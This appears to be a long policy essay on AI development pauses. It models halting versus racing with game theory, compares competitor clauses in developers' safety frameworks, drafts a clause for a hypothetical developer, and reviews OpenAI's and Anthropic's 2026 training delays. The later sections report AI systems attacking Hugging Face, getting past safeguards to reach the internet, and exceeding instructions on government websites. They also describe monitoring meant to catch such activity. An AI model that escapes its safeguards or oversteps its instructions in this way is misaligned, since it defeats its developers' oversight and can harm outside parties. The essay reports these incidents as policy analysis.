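Suppose Larkfield has one serious competitor, Marlow, and each can either halt or race. The table gives Larkfield's payoffs, and Marlow's mirror them. The numbers are illustrative and represent everything a developer cares about, including avoiding a disaster.

| | Marlow halts | Marlow races |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield halts | 4 | 0 |
| Larkfield races, if overtaking a halted rival is worth 3 | 3 | 2 |
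| Larkfield races, if overtaking a halted rival is worth 5 | 5 | 2 |

If overtaking is worth 3, each developer would like to be ahead but would prefer that both stopped, perhaps because an unsafe model would hurt its maker too. If q is the chance that Marlow halts, Larkfield can expect 4q from halting and 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, from racing. Halting is therefore better only when q is above two-thirds. At even odds, Larkfield would race, even though neither developer wants to take advantage of the other.

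Game theorists call this an assurance game, and visibility can solve it. If Larkfield halts first and Marlow can see it, Marlow gets 4 by halting and 3 by racing, so it halts. Larkfield can work this out beforehand, so it has a good reason to go first, without any contract or fine. But halting is Marlow's better choice only if it is more than two-thirds sure that Larkfield's halt is real. Outside confirmation of a halt therefore helps competitors as much as it helps the public.

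If overtaking is worth 5, Larkfield can expect 5q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 3q, from racing. That is more than the 4q it can expect from halting, whatever the value of q, so halting is never best and the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. Marlow will race whether or not it sees Larkfield halt, and it can use a public notice to decide when to start courting Larkfield's customers.

Visibility can still help in the second game if the developers face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose they choose every month, and each promises to halt for as long as the other does, but to race from then on if it catches the other racing. A cheat gets 5 a month until the other developer notices and 2 a month afterwards, compared with a steady 4 for keeping the promise. If d is the chance that the race continues for another month, and a cheat goes unnoticed for k months, cheating doesn't pay as long as

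dᵏ ≥ 1/3

If the race has a 90% chance of continuing each month, the developers can take ten months to catch a cheat. At 70% they have three months, and at 50% they have one. The monthly confirmation in Larkfield's clause 9 would be fast enough in all three cases, but an annual audit would be too slow even at 90%. The checks need to speed up as the end of the race approaches, and they fail completely if one month of secret work is enough to win.

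Larkfield may not know which game it is playing. Suppose Marlow is racing now and would follow a visible halt with probability p. An irreversible halt gives Larkfield 4p on average, compared with 2 for carrying on, so halting is better only if p is above 50%. If Larkfield can resume after seeing Marlow race on, and still gets 1.5, a halt is worth trying once p is above 20%. If a failed attempt leaves Larkfield with 1.9, p only has to be above about 5%. A short public halt, with a set date for checking whether anyone has joined, therefore makes sense even when the competitor will probably refuse.

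Karnofsky doubts that the AI industry fits even the prisoner's dilemma. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He did not name them, so outsiders cannot check this claim. Some of these companies might still accept a joint halt if they could trust it. But a company that would rather race than join even a universal halt will keep going when it sees others stop, unless a law or a shortage of chips prevents it.

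### What formal race models add

The best-known model of an AI race is *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Its speed is its ability minus its safety. The fastest team builds the first powerful AI, and the chance of avoiding disaster equals that team's level of safety.

The model also has a measure of enmity, e. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins as long as the winner is safe. When e is 1, it thinks losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

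Suppose two teams know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also its chance of a safe victory. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the trailing team, so it overtakes only if s is greater than Δ ÷ e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of exactly Δ ÷ e, up to the maximum of 1.

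With a lead of 0.25 and an enmity of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance falls to 50%, and at 0.25 the leader can be completely safe. The common claim that a leader can slow down only by the length of its lead therefore holds in the model only if the loser hates losing as much as it fears disaster. If the teams are less hostile, the same lead allows more safety.

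Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams can raise the danger, and that the danger rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's abilities. This doesn't settle whether halts should be visible, because in their model each team chooses its safety once and can't halt or respond to another team's halt. The result does suggest that a developer should be more willing to publish proof that it has stopped than details of how far it had got. Larkfield's public notice, which omits the model's size, roughly does this.

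*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, explains that developers are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, share the gains from cooperating and the harm from failing to, lose little by cooperating alone, and gain little by exploiting a rival that cooperates. A drafter has most control over how much a developer loses by cooperating alone. Suppose Larkfield keeps selling its older models during a halt, which raises its payoff from halting alone from 0 to 1. In the first game, it then needs only a 50% chance that Marlow will halt, down from two-thirds.

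*To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and colleagues, models developers that copy whichever strategy has been doing well. In the model, developers that ignored safety tended to win when a decisive lead was achievable soon, but this conflicted with the public interest only at some levels of risk. In a longer race with low risks, strict safety rules could make society worse off.

These models mostly assume that the winner takes a prize the others can't share, and that a developer can't copy its rival's work. In practice, developers that come second still earn billions and learn from the leader's AI models. The theoretical models help the drafter work out which facts about a competitor matter, but the drafter still has to find those facts.

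### Clauses that let a developer carry on

Drafters have mostly dealt with competitors by writing exceptions. METR's 2023 proposal, which Karnofsky's essay reproduces, would let a developer keep scaling if it believed other developers' scaling posed unacceptably high risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would also have to keep working with governments on immediate limits for all developers, including itself. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

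The developer judges all of this itself, and two developers with the same clause could each cite the other as a reason to continue. But both would first have to tell a government that their work was dangerous, which no company would find easy. A government that heard this from two leading developers at once would have better grounds to act than any test score could provide.

Karnofsky would now tone down the references to unacceptable and immediate risk, partly because of the grey zone. His objection to the wording is fair, but a drafter can address it without dropping the duty, because even in the grey zone a company can truthfully say, "We can no longer show that this work is safe."

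Anthropic's first version was much narrower. Williams and Freund quote a footnote in RSP 1.0 that allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when "a clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. Two ordinary competitors could hardly use that clause against each other. Version 2.0 required only that another developer had passed, or was on track to imminently pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Two developers without those safeguards in a close race would both meet that condition at the same time. Anthropic promised that if it used the clause, it would invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

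Other developers wrote similar exceptions in 2025. Google DeepMind warned in its framework that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones. Two developers with that clause could wait for each other indefinitely. Meta's framework used the test of whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, a condition that becomes harder to meet once anyone else releases a similar model.

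OpenAI's clause was the most carefully designed. If OpenAI could rigorously confirm that another developer had built or released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, it could reduce its own safeguards. But it would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition would prevent two developers with this clause from taking turns lowering their safeguards by citing each other, because they could not both be the more protective one. Both could still drop to just above the level of the least careful developer.

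| Clause | Who judges the condition | Could two developers with the same clause both keep going? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 2023 proposal | The developer | Yes, but both would have to admit that their work was unsafe |
| RSP 1.0 | Anthropic | Only in an extreme emergency |
| RSP 2.0 | Anthropic | Yes, if both were near a threshold with weak safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Google DeepMind | Yes, each could wait for the other |
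| Meta, 2025 | Meta | Yes, once similar models existed |
| OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI, which must share evidence that it is more protective | Yes, if a third developer was less careful than both |
| RSP 3.0, marginal risk | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, using the executives' analysis | Yes, if each added little to the other's risk |
| RSP 3.0, promises to delay | Anthropic | Yes, if the race was close and neither had strong safeguards |

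### The trouble with marginal risk

Several of these clauses depend on marginal risk, the risk that one developer adds to what others already pose. A single company is often right to consider this, since withholding a model achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, but it becomes a problem when every company reasons this way.

Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 0.1% if nobody offers a dangerous model, 2% if one developer does, and 2.2% if two do. Larkfield and Marlow both offer one. Each company calculates that, given the other's model, its own adds only 0.2 percentage points to the risk. Both calculations are correct, but together the companies have added 2.1 points, and their two analyses account for only 0.4 of them. If both withdrew their models, the risk would fall from 2.2% to 0.1%.

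Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has some protection against this. If Anthropic determines that risk across the industry is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' in its Risk Report. It must also explain how the comparison affected the decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the existing risk.

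These duties would make a decision to continue much easier to criticise, but they don't require a calculation of what would happen if every developer in the same position continued. In the example above, that figure is 2.1 points, and it shows what governments could achieve by stopping both companies. A drafter who allows marginal-risk arguments should require this figure as well as the marginal one.

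### Anthropic's promises to delay

Version 3.0 also contains two promises to delay development and deployment. One applies when Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The other applies when there is strong evidence that every competitor that has or is about to have such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. In that case, Anthropic must delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

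Suppose Larkfield and Marlow both adopt these promises and are each about to build a highly capable model with weak safeguards. Neither is clearly ahead, and neither has a competitor with strong safeguards to match, so both can continue without breaking either promise, even though this is when a joint halt would do the most good.

The promises work better if one company stops for some other reason. If Marlow halts and lets outsiders confirm it, Larkfield may have clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model. Larkfield then has to delay until it can make a strong safety argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. One company's halt could therefore oblige another to stop, but only if the halt is visible. But neither promise requires any company to stop first, and a third developer close behind would release Larkfield from its duty.

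The standard of evidence also favours carrying on. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Karnofsky points out that it is very hard to know how well competitors protect their models, or how capable those models are while they are still in training or used only internally. He describes the promises as a signal of Anthropic's intentions, not a solution to the coordination problem, and thinks their upsides and downsides are both fairly low. I agree about the upsides. The promises would be stronger if competing developers gave the same outside evaluator enough access to confirm when one of the conditions held.

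A third commitment covers safeguards that a competitor has already adopted. If a competitor's measure is significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could match it for no more effort or cost, the company will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything. Two developers that made this promise would tend to raise each other's standards, spreading cheap improvements but probably not expensive ones.

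Amodei believes this kind of upward pressure is strong. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always take more interest in a practice after hearing about it from a few candidates. He adds that this works best for the leading company, although leading also speeds up the whole field. Karnofsky, however, expects a pause to help competitors recruit. Both could be right, because copying a safety practice that attracts staff and sacrifices little is very different from copying a halt that gives up the lead.

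### How much time a lead buys

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises Amodei's September argument that AI developers in democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down by more, he argues, those projects could overtake them, run the risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and give China the means to dominate democracies militarily.

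Estimates suggest that the lead is short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the gap between American companies seldom exceeds a few months, and that their lead over Chinese models is seldom longer than six to twelve months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. These comparisons use released models, so the lead inside the companies could be much larger or smaller.

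Amodei also wrote that an extra year or two spent making models safer could greatly reduce the risk. That is longer than most of these estimates of the lead, so by his own figures the United States could not gain that much time just by using up its lead. It would have to lengthen the lead or reach an agreement with China, and he wants it to try both. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes him as expecting his proposed measures to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years.

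The argument about China is also weaker than it seems when applied to a single company. If Larkfield halts while other American developers continue, Larkfield loses its place but the United States keeps its lead. Larkfield is limited by its lead over its nearest American competitor, which is a few months at most. China becomes the main constraint only when the American companies stop together. Amodei's plan therefore has companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits before, or alongside, any deal with China. He notes that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

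A halt would also probably shorten the American lead by less than a month for each month it lasted. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American developers would slow Chinese ones too, partly because the American models available to them would be less capable. If Chinese progress during an American halt ran at a fraction r of its usual speed, a lead of L months would last L ÷ r months. At half speed, for example, a nine-month lead would last eighteen months.

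Nobody knows what r would be. Anthropic says Chinese developers have stayed close because of loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation of American models, and that a shortage of computing power limits their ability to keep up. Anthropic benefits commercially from tighter controls on its competitors, so its account should be treated with some caution. Chinese companies would also have a strong reason to put more effort into their own research once there was less to copy.

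A country with more computing power could catch up after a halt. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the quality of models depends mainly on computing power, so America's advantage in chips carries over to its models, while better methods spread quickly between the two countries. If so, the US would lose less by halting than the gap between released models suggests, as long as it kept its advantage in chips. But once AI does much of the research, a lead of a few months could grow quickly, and a country that fell behind might not get the chance to catch up.

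Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but questions what it means to lead. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots in its factories, and a small advantage on a benchmark doesn't necessarily mean having more military drones. He also warns that a very large American lead could make China think it is running out of time to act, and cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics that considered whether Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the lead became permanent. A longer lead would give American developers more time, but it could also make China more willing to interfere with their work.

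### Whether somebody should stop first

The AI Futures Project draws the opposite conclusion from the short lead. Lifland argues on its behalf that making the risk very small would require many years of slower development, far more than the lead allows, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China seems set on racing regardless, he would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing.

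This is a reversible first move, like the one Larkfield considered with Marlow, and the case for it depends on how likely China is to follow. Amodei called the chances of China joining a global pause "very low" but added that "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). If "very low" means about 5%, the earlier payoffs would justify talks and perhaps a short delay, since little would be lost if the attempt failed, but not a long pause by the United States alone.

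The two sides also disagree about how bad the race is. In the example, racing together was worth 2. Someone who thinks the race will probably end in disaster might put it at 0.5, and then even an irreversible halt is worth trying if the chance that the competitor will follow is more than one in eight. Lifland and Amodei could therefore agree about how likely China is to follow and still disagree about whether to stop first.

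There is little evidence about how China would react to an actual halt. Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) reported that the Chinese foreign ministry responded angrily to Amodei's September essay, which called for both a global slowdown and curbs on China's AI capabilities. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quoted a technology analyst who called it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. This suggests that an offer of restraint is less convincing when it comes with new restrictions on the other side. But China was responding to a company executive's essay, and it might respond differently if the US government stopped its own developers and offered proof that they had stopped.

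Karnofsky's remaining argument against going first is that a leader loses its bargaining position if it falls behind. An offer to call off a race is more convincing from whoever is winning it, but that is a weak reason to make no offer at all. It supports making the offer while the leader is still ahead and keeping the first halt short.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, argued in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) that safety depends partly on "capability restraint", the ability to steer and limit AI development when safety requires it. Developers can restrain themselves individually or together. On this view, governments and companies should build that ability now, even if they disagree about when to use it.

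The Washington think tank IFP reports that in July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies similarly asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines for managing rapid capability growth and to prepare verification methods. It also recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on both.

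I find this the most convincing of the four positions, because better verification helps in both games. In the first, it gives each developer the confidence to stop, and in the second, it exposes cheating before the cheaters gain an advantage. If Karnofsky is right that some companies would refuse to join, a government that wanted to stop them would need the same tools. The main risk is delay, because the tools could take too long to build and companies might use the work as a reason to postpone any restraint. A government able to halt every developer could also abuse that power, so the tools would need legal limits.

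### A competitor clause for Larkfield

Clause 10 already lets Larkfield end a stop for reasons other than safety after six months, with the public consent of an independent trustee. Larkfield now needs a rule for when competition is a good enough reason:

> 11. Larkfield may ask the trustee to end a stop because of competition only if the outside reviewer confirms that named competitors are doing the work the stop forbids without equivalent safeguards. Larkfield may not name a competitor that is doing this work only under a clause like this one. Before resuming, Larkfield will state publicly that it cannot show its work to be safe, and publish the risk it adds and the total risk if every developer in its position did the same. Permission lasts ninety days at a time. Larkfield will stop again within seven days if all the named competitors stop and an outsider with the access described in clause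 9 confirms that they have. Every notice of a stop will repeat this offer.

Suppose Larkfield and Marlow both have this clause and have stopped, while a third developer, Tarn, keeps going without safeguards. After six months, each may ask to resume but must name Tarn. If Tarn then stops, both must stop within a week.

The second sentence prevents circular justifications. Without it, Larkfield could resume because of Tarn, and Marlow could resume because of Larkfield. Ninety days later, Larkfield could renew its permission by naming Marlow. The two could then carry on by citing each other, even after Tarn had stopped.

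The reviewer needs evidence from inside the competitor, which is easiest to get if the same evaluators work at several companies. If the competitor refuses access, the reviewer must rely on its released models and published reports, and may not be able to confirm anything about its internal work. Larkfield would then have to keep its own work stopped, which its managers will find hard to accept. But most competitors are secretive, and if suspicion alone were enough, that secrecy would be grounds for Larkfield to resume.

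Larkfield's offer to stop again is public, so that any developer can accept it without negotiating privately. Larkfield's lawyers should still check the offer against competition law, because regulators might treat coordinated halts as an agreement to restrict supply.

The industry's leaders are a few months apart, so Larkfield could lose its lead during the six months before it was allowed to use the clause. A company that can't accept that risk should promise a shorter stop from the start. The payoffs above suggest that even a stop of several weeks is worth announcing if it gives competitors a real chance to join.

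## Judging the training delays of late 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their most advanced work for weeks and gave safety as the reason. Neither was following rules as strict as Larkfield's. One of OpenAI's halts was partly caused by a danger level in its published framework, and another was caused by an incident. Nine months after removing the pause commitment from its policy, Anthropic delayed a training run. The main questions about each delay are whether the company had written down the trigger beforehand, what work stopped, what would allow it to restart, and whether anyone outside the company could check.

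### How the delays unfolded

The trouble began in July, when an OpenAI system attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an internal security test. OpenAI's researchers took about a week to notice, according to 杨 in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*. OpenAI froze some research projects, then restarted them one at a time under tighter controls.

In early August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyberattack abilities in Astra, its next model, and that it was slowing the model down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. By then OpenAI had suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Anthropic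 saw no need to pause at the time (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

By 11 September, OpenAI had launched the model as GPT-6 Astra, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that rival companies might coordinate a voluntary pause. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the next morning. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, and Altman agreed at half past twelve. That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. None of the three posts, as Berkowitz quotes them, committed its author to stopping anything in particular.

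On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got past safeguards meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI stopped that run and, within six days, paused other work on its most capable models. On 28 September, it held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

Anthropic followed on 30 November, when Amodei announced that the company had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He also said that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposals later that day.

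### OpenAI's two slowdowns

In August, a written limit seems to have partly worked. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required protections for models at the "critical" level during development, not just before release, and OpenAI slowed down when it could not show that Astra was below that level. Anthropic had similarly added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 when it could not rule out a danger.

But Altman said no single event had decided the matter. He pointed to a series of research findings, some showing varying degrees of misalignment in models that were improving faster than OpenAI's researchers had expected. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the threshold would have stopped anything without the Hugging Face attack and these findings.

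The end of the August halt was also hard to judge. OpenAI restarted some of the work under a new monitoring system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that the system adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. OpenAI needs this extra computing power even after the halt, so it is stronger evidence of the company's seriousness than the two lost weeks. But 刘 also reports that some readers asked what evidence would ever show that OpenAI had finished securing its systems, and others wondered whether companies would start blaming safety for training runs that had simply gone badly.

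OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that some of the new protections went beyond the framework and that the company would revise it with outside help. Amending a limit during a halt is risky, even when the change seems to tighten it, because readers then have two standards for judging the restart.

The September pause had a different kind of trigger, a failed assumption in a safety case. OpenAI's safety case for its training assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. When the first assumption failed, OpenAI stopped the run, then extended the halt to all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. This is how a safety-case trigger should work, because an assumption that is wrong in one run may be wrong in others. But OpenAI was judging its own safety case, and different managers could have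 fixed the problem and continued training.

OpenAI described the restart condition in two ways. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI's incident report required the company to confirm that it had closed the gap and to do more red-teaming, both of which an evaluator with access could check. In a statement quoted in Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", but nobody else can check whether it is confident.

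Accounts of the cause also differed. IANS linked the pause to the 20 September incident, while Condon linked it to earlier cases in which OpenAI's agents had exceeded their instructions on government websites. OpenAI had disclosed those cases only hours before the pause. Both may have contributed, but with a notice like Larkfield's, which has one entry for the cause, readers would not have had to guess.

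The hold on GPT-6.1 Astra was even vaguer. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. A developer should be free to reject a model on those grounds, but unless it publishes the bar, outsiders cannot tell whether the next version met it or the company lowered it.

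### What Anthropic put off

Anthropic's delay had no public trigger. Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He described Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time", so for now they depend on its discretion.

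Anthropic declared on 10 November that its AI research threshold had been met, and its delay that month was close to what its old policy demanded at a similar threshold. At most, this kept the spirit of the promise the company had withdrawn, because the old rule would have held work back until specified safeguards were ready, whereas the new delay has a target month and an unpublished standard.

The delay covers the start of pretraining. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) explains that Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) first says that Anthropic was holding off a release, but later describes the delay correctly. The distinction matters because customers would notice a delayed release at once, while a delay to pretraining may not affect what they can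 buy for many months.

On 4 December, Anthropic cofounder Jared Kaplan argued that delaying only pretraining is a weak limit because companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports his example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which had almost the same score for pretraining. Anthropic's internal capability index put GPT-4o at 127 and o1 at 142.5, so the difference came from later training.

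Kaplan was criticising an OpenAI proposal, but the argument applies equally to a six-week delay in pretraining. Anthropic can partly answer it, because it moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models for users to projects that include alignment. If those employees would otherwise have spent the six weeks on reinforcement learning, moving them slowed that work too. But chips matter at least as much as people, and the transfer does not show what Anthropic did with the computing power it had set aside for pretraining.

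A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another commenter replied that Amodei had been so public about the delay that an employee would probably expose a sham. That is some protection, but an employee would have to know the original schedule and be willing to reveal it.

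The length of the delay is also hard to verify, because Anthropic announced both the original date and the new one afterwards. A move from November to January could be anywhere from just under five weeks to 13 weeks. Amodei's "at least six weeks" rules out the shortest gaps, but nobody outside the company can check the original date. If Anthropic's August risk report had said when the next pretraining run was due, outsiders could have measured the delay.

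Anthropic also did not disclose the delay promptly. It announced the delay on the last day of the month in which pretraining should have begun. That was 11 days after the company's shares began trading, following an offering that raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Amodei wrote only that Anthropic had made the decision "recently", so it is unclear whether the company decided before or after investors bought their shares.

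### The 14-day wait

Anthropic announced its other measure as a continuing rule. After training each model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to improve the capabilities of later models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the rule is experimental and that Amodei called it a small first step.

This delay is better drafted than the pretraining delay, because Anthropic published the trigger, the forbidden use and the length of the wait before it had to apply them to any future model. But Anthropic could decide that a model does not qualify, and only people inside the company can see whether staff follow the rule. The legal waiting period that Amodei proposed has the same weaknesses.

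The wait probably slows research very little. Suppose five models a year qualify, roughly Anthropic's pace of major releases in 2026, and each makes research 10% faster than the one before. With a 14-day wait for each model, staff would spend 70 days a year using a slightly older one, and the company would lose about seven days' worth of progress. The 10% is a guess, but even at 30% the loss would be only 21 days. Amodei wants a law to require 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's own wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one it asks the government to impose on everyone.

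The rule places little burden on Anthropic, but it is still useful. It gives testers two weeks in which nobody is already building on the model, and a company that practises a short wait may find a longer one easier. But a light burden also makes the rule easy to keep, so after two years of faithful compliance we would still know little about whether Anthropic would observe a much more burdensome halt.

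The table compares the cases. "Framework" means that the company's published safety framework contributed to the decision.

| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic's pretraining delay | Anthropic's 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger written beforehand? | Partly: the "critical" cyber level | Partly: the assumptions of an internal safety case | No public trigger | Yes, but loosely worded |
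| What stopped | Some reinforcement learning; the largest run for longer | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | The start of one pretraining run | Use of a new model to improve later ones |
| What continued | Smaller runs, and preparations to release Astra | Work on less capable models | Sales of existing models, and at least some other research | Other uses of the model |
| Restart condition | Better monitoring and security, with no public pass mark | A confirmed repair and more red-teaming | A higher standard, not published; expected in January | 14 days |
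| Could an outsider check? | Hardly | Only with access | Only with access | Only with access |
| Disclosure | In stages, during the halt | Within six days of the incident | In the last days of November | In advance |
| Cost | No estimate of the delay; about 20% more computing for monitored work | "Real", by OpenAI's account | At least six weeks on one run | Probably days a year |
| Framework or discretion? | Both | Mostly discretion | Discretion | Discretion |

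### What the delays cost

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If the nearest American competitor is three months behind, six weeks is almost half the lead. Six weeks is also 12% to 23% of a lead of six to twelve months over Chinese developers.

These figures assume that competitors kept moving and that the delay holds up every later stage by the same amount, but neither is certain. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post estimated that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much during the autumn. If so, both companies fell behind other developers, but the gap between them hardly changed. The final model may also arrive less than six weeks late if the 100 employees improve methods that Anthropic would have needed anyway.

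Both companies also released new models in November, the month of Anthropic's delay. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 on its capabilities index, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169, and found GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain equalled about four months of progress at that rate.

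The companies did not contradict themselves by releasing these models. Anthropic delayed because it thought its security and alignment were not good enough for a more powerful generation, which is a separate question from whether Fable 5.2 was safe to sell. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra shows that OpenAI had restarted at least some testing by mid-November, though not that it had met both of its published conditions. But the word "pause" did not mean that frontier capabilities had stopped advancing.

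The halts also came one after another. Anthropic carried on in August while OpenAI's largest run was on hold, and published the system card for Opus 5.5 in September. By the time Anthropic postponed pretraining, OpenAI had a new flagship on sale. In terms of the game between Larkfield and Marlow, each company halted while the other raced. Neither seems to have suffered badly, which suggests that a company can halt for a few weeks without serious harm to its position, even if its competitor keeps going. OpenAI remained near the front after halting twice in three months and warning that it would have to do so again, although Karnofsky had feared that a company pausing alone in the grey zone would look deluded and spur on its competitors.

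A shortage of computing power may have made the delays less of a financial sacrifice for OpenAI. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because of the shortage. A company short of computing power gives up less by pausing training, since it can use the freed chips for paying customers. This does not prove that OpenAI had a second motive, because it had already decided to slow down in August for reasons connected with real incidents. But it does make it harder to judge how much OpenAI gave up, and therefore how sincere it was.

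### OpenAI's proposal for a shared stopping point

*People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI essay by Altman and Brockman, goes beyond single delays by arguing that the company must keep building smarter AI and that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI wants companies to share the limits so that careful ones are not left behind.

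OpenAI proposed measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a pretrained model predicts the next fragment of text. A perplexity of 3 means the prediction is as uncertain as an even choice among three fragments. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is lower when prediction is better. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

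Perplexity appeals to drafters because it is a number rather than a phrase like "meaningfully improved", and a developer can track it during training. But each company measures it on its own private computer code. Kaplan published Anthropic's scores and noted that they cannot be compared with OpenAI's for that reason. Two developers could both report a loss of 0.76 and have models of very different ability. A developer could also make its test code harder to predict and so stay above the limit for longer. The companies would need a common test set, held by somebody else and kept out of all their training data.

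Even with a common test set, a limit on perplexity would miss anything a model learns after pretraining, as GPT-4o and o1 illustrate. The limit could still serve as one of several triggers, or signal that more expensive tests are due. OpenAI has suggested that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which would add a safety condition to the numerical limit.

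Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the essay does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI has proposed a way to measure the trigger for a stopping commitment but has not specified most of the other parts. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the essay, dismissed it as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, since OpenAI openly asks for agreement on the details, but it is a fair description of what binds the company today.

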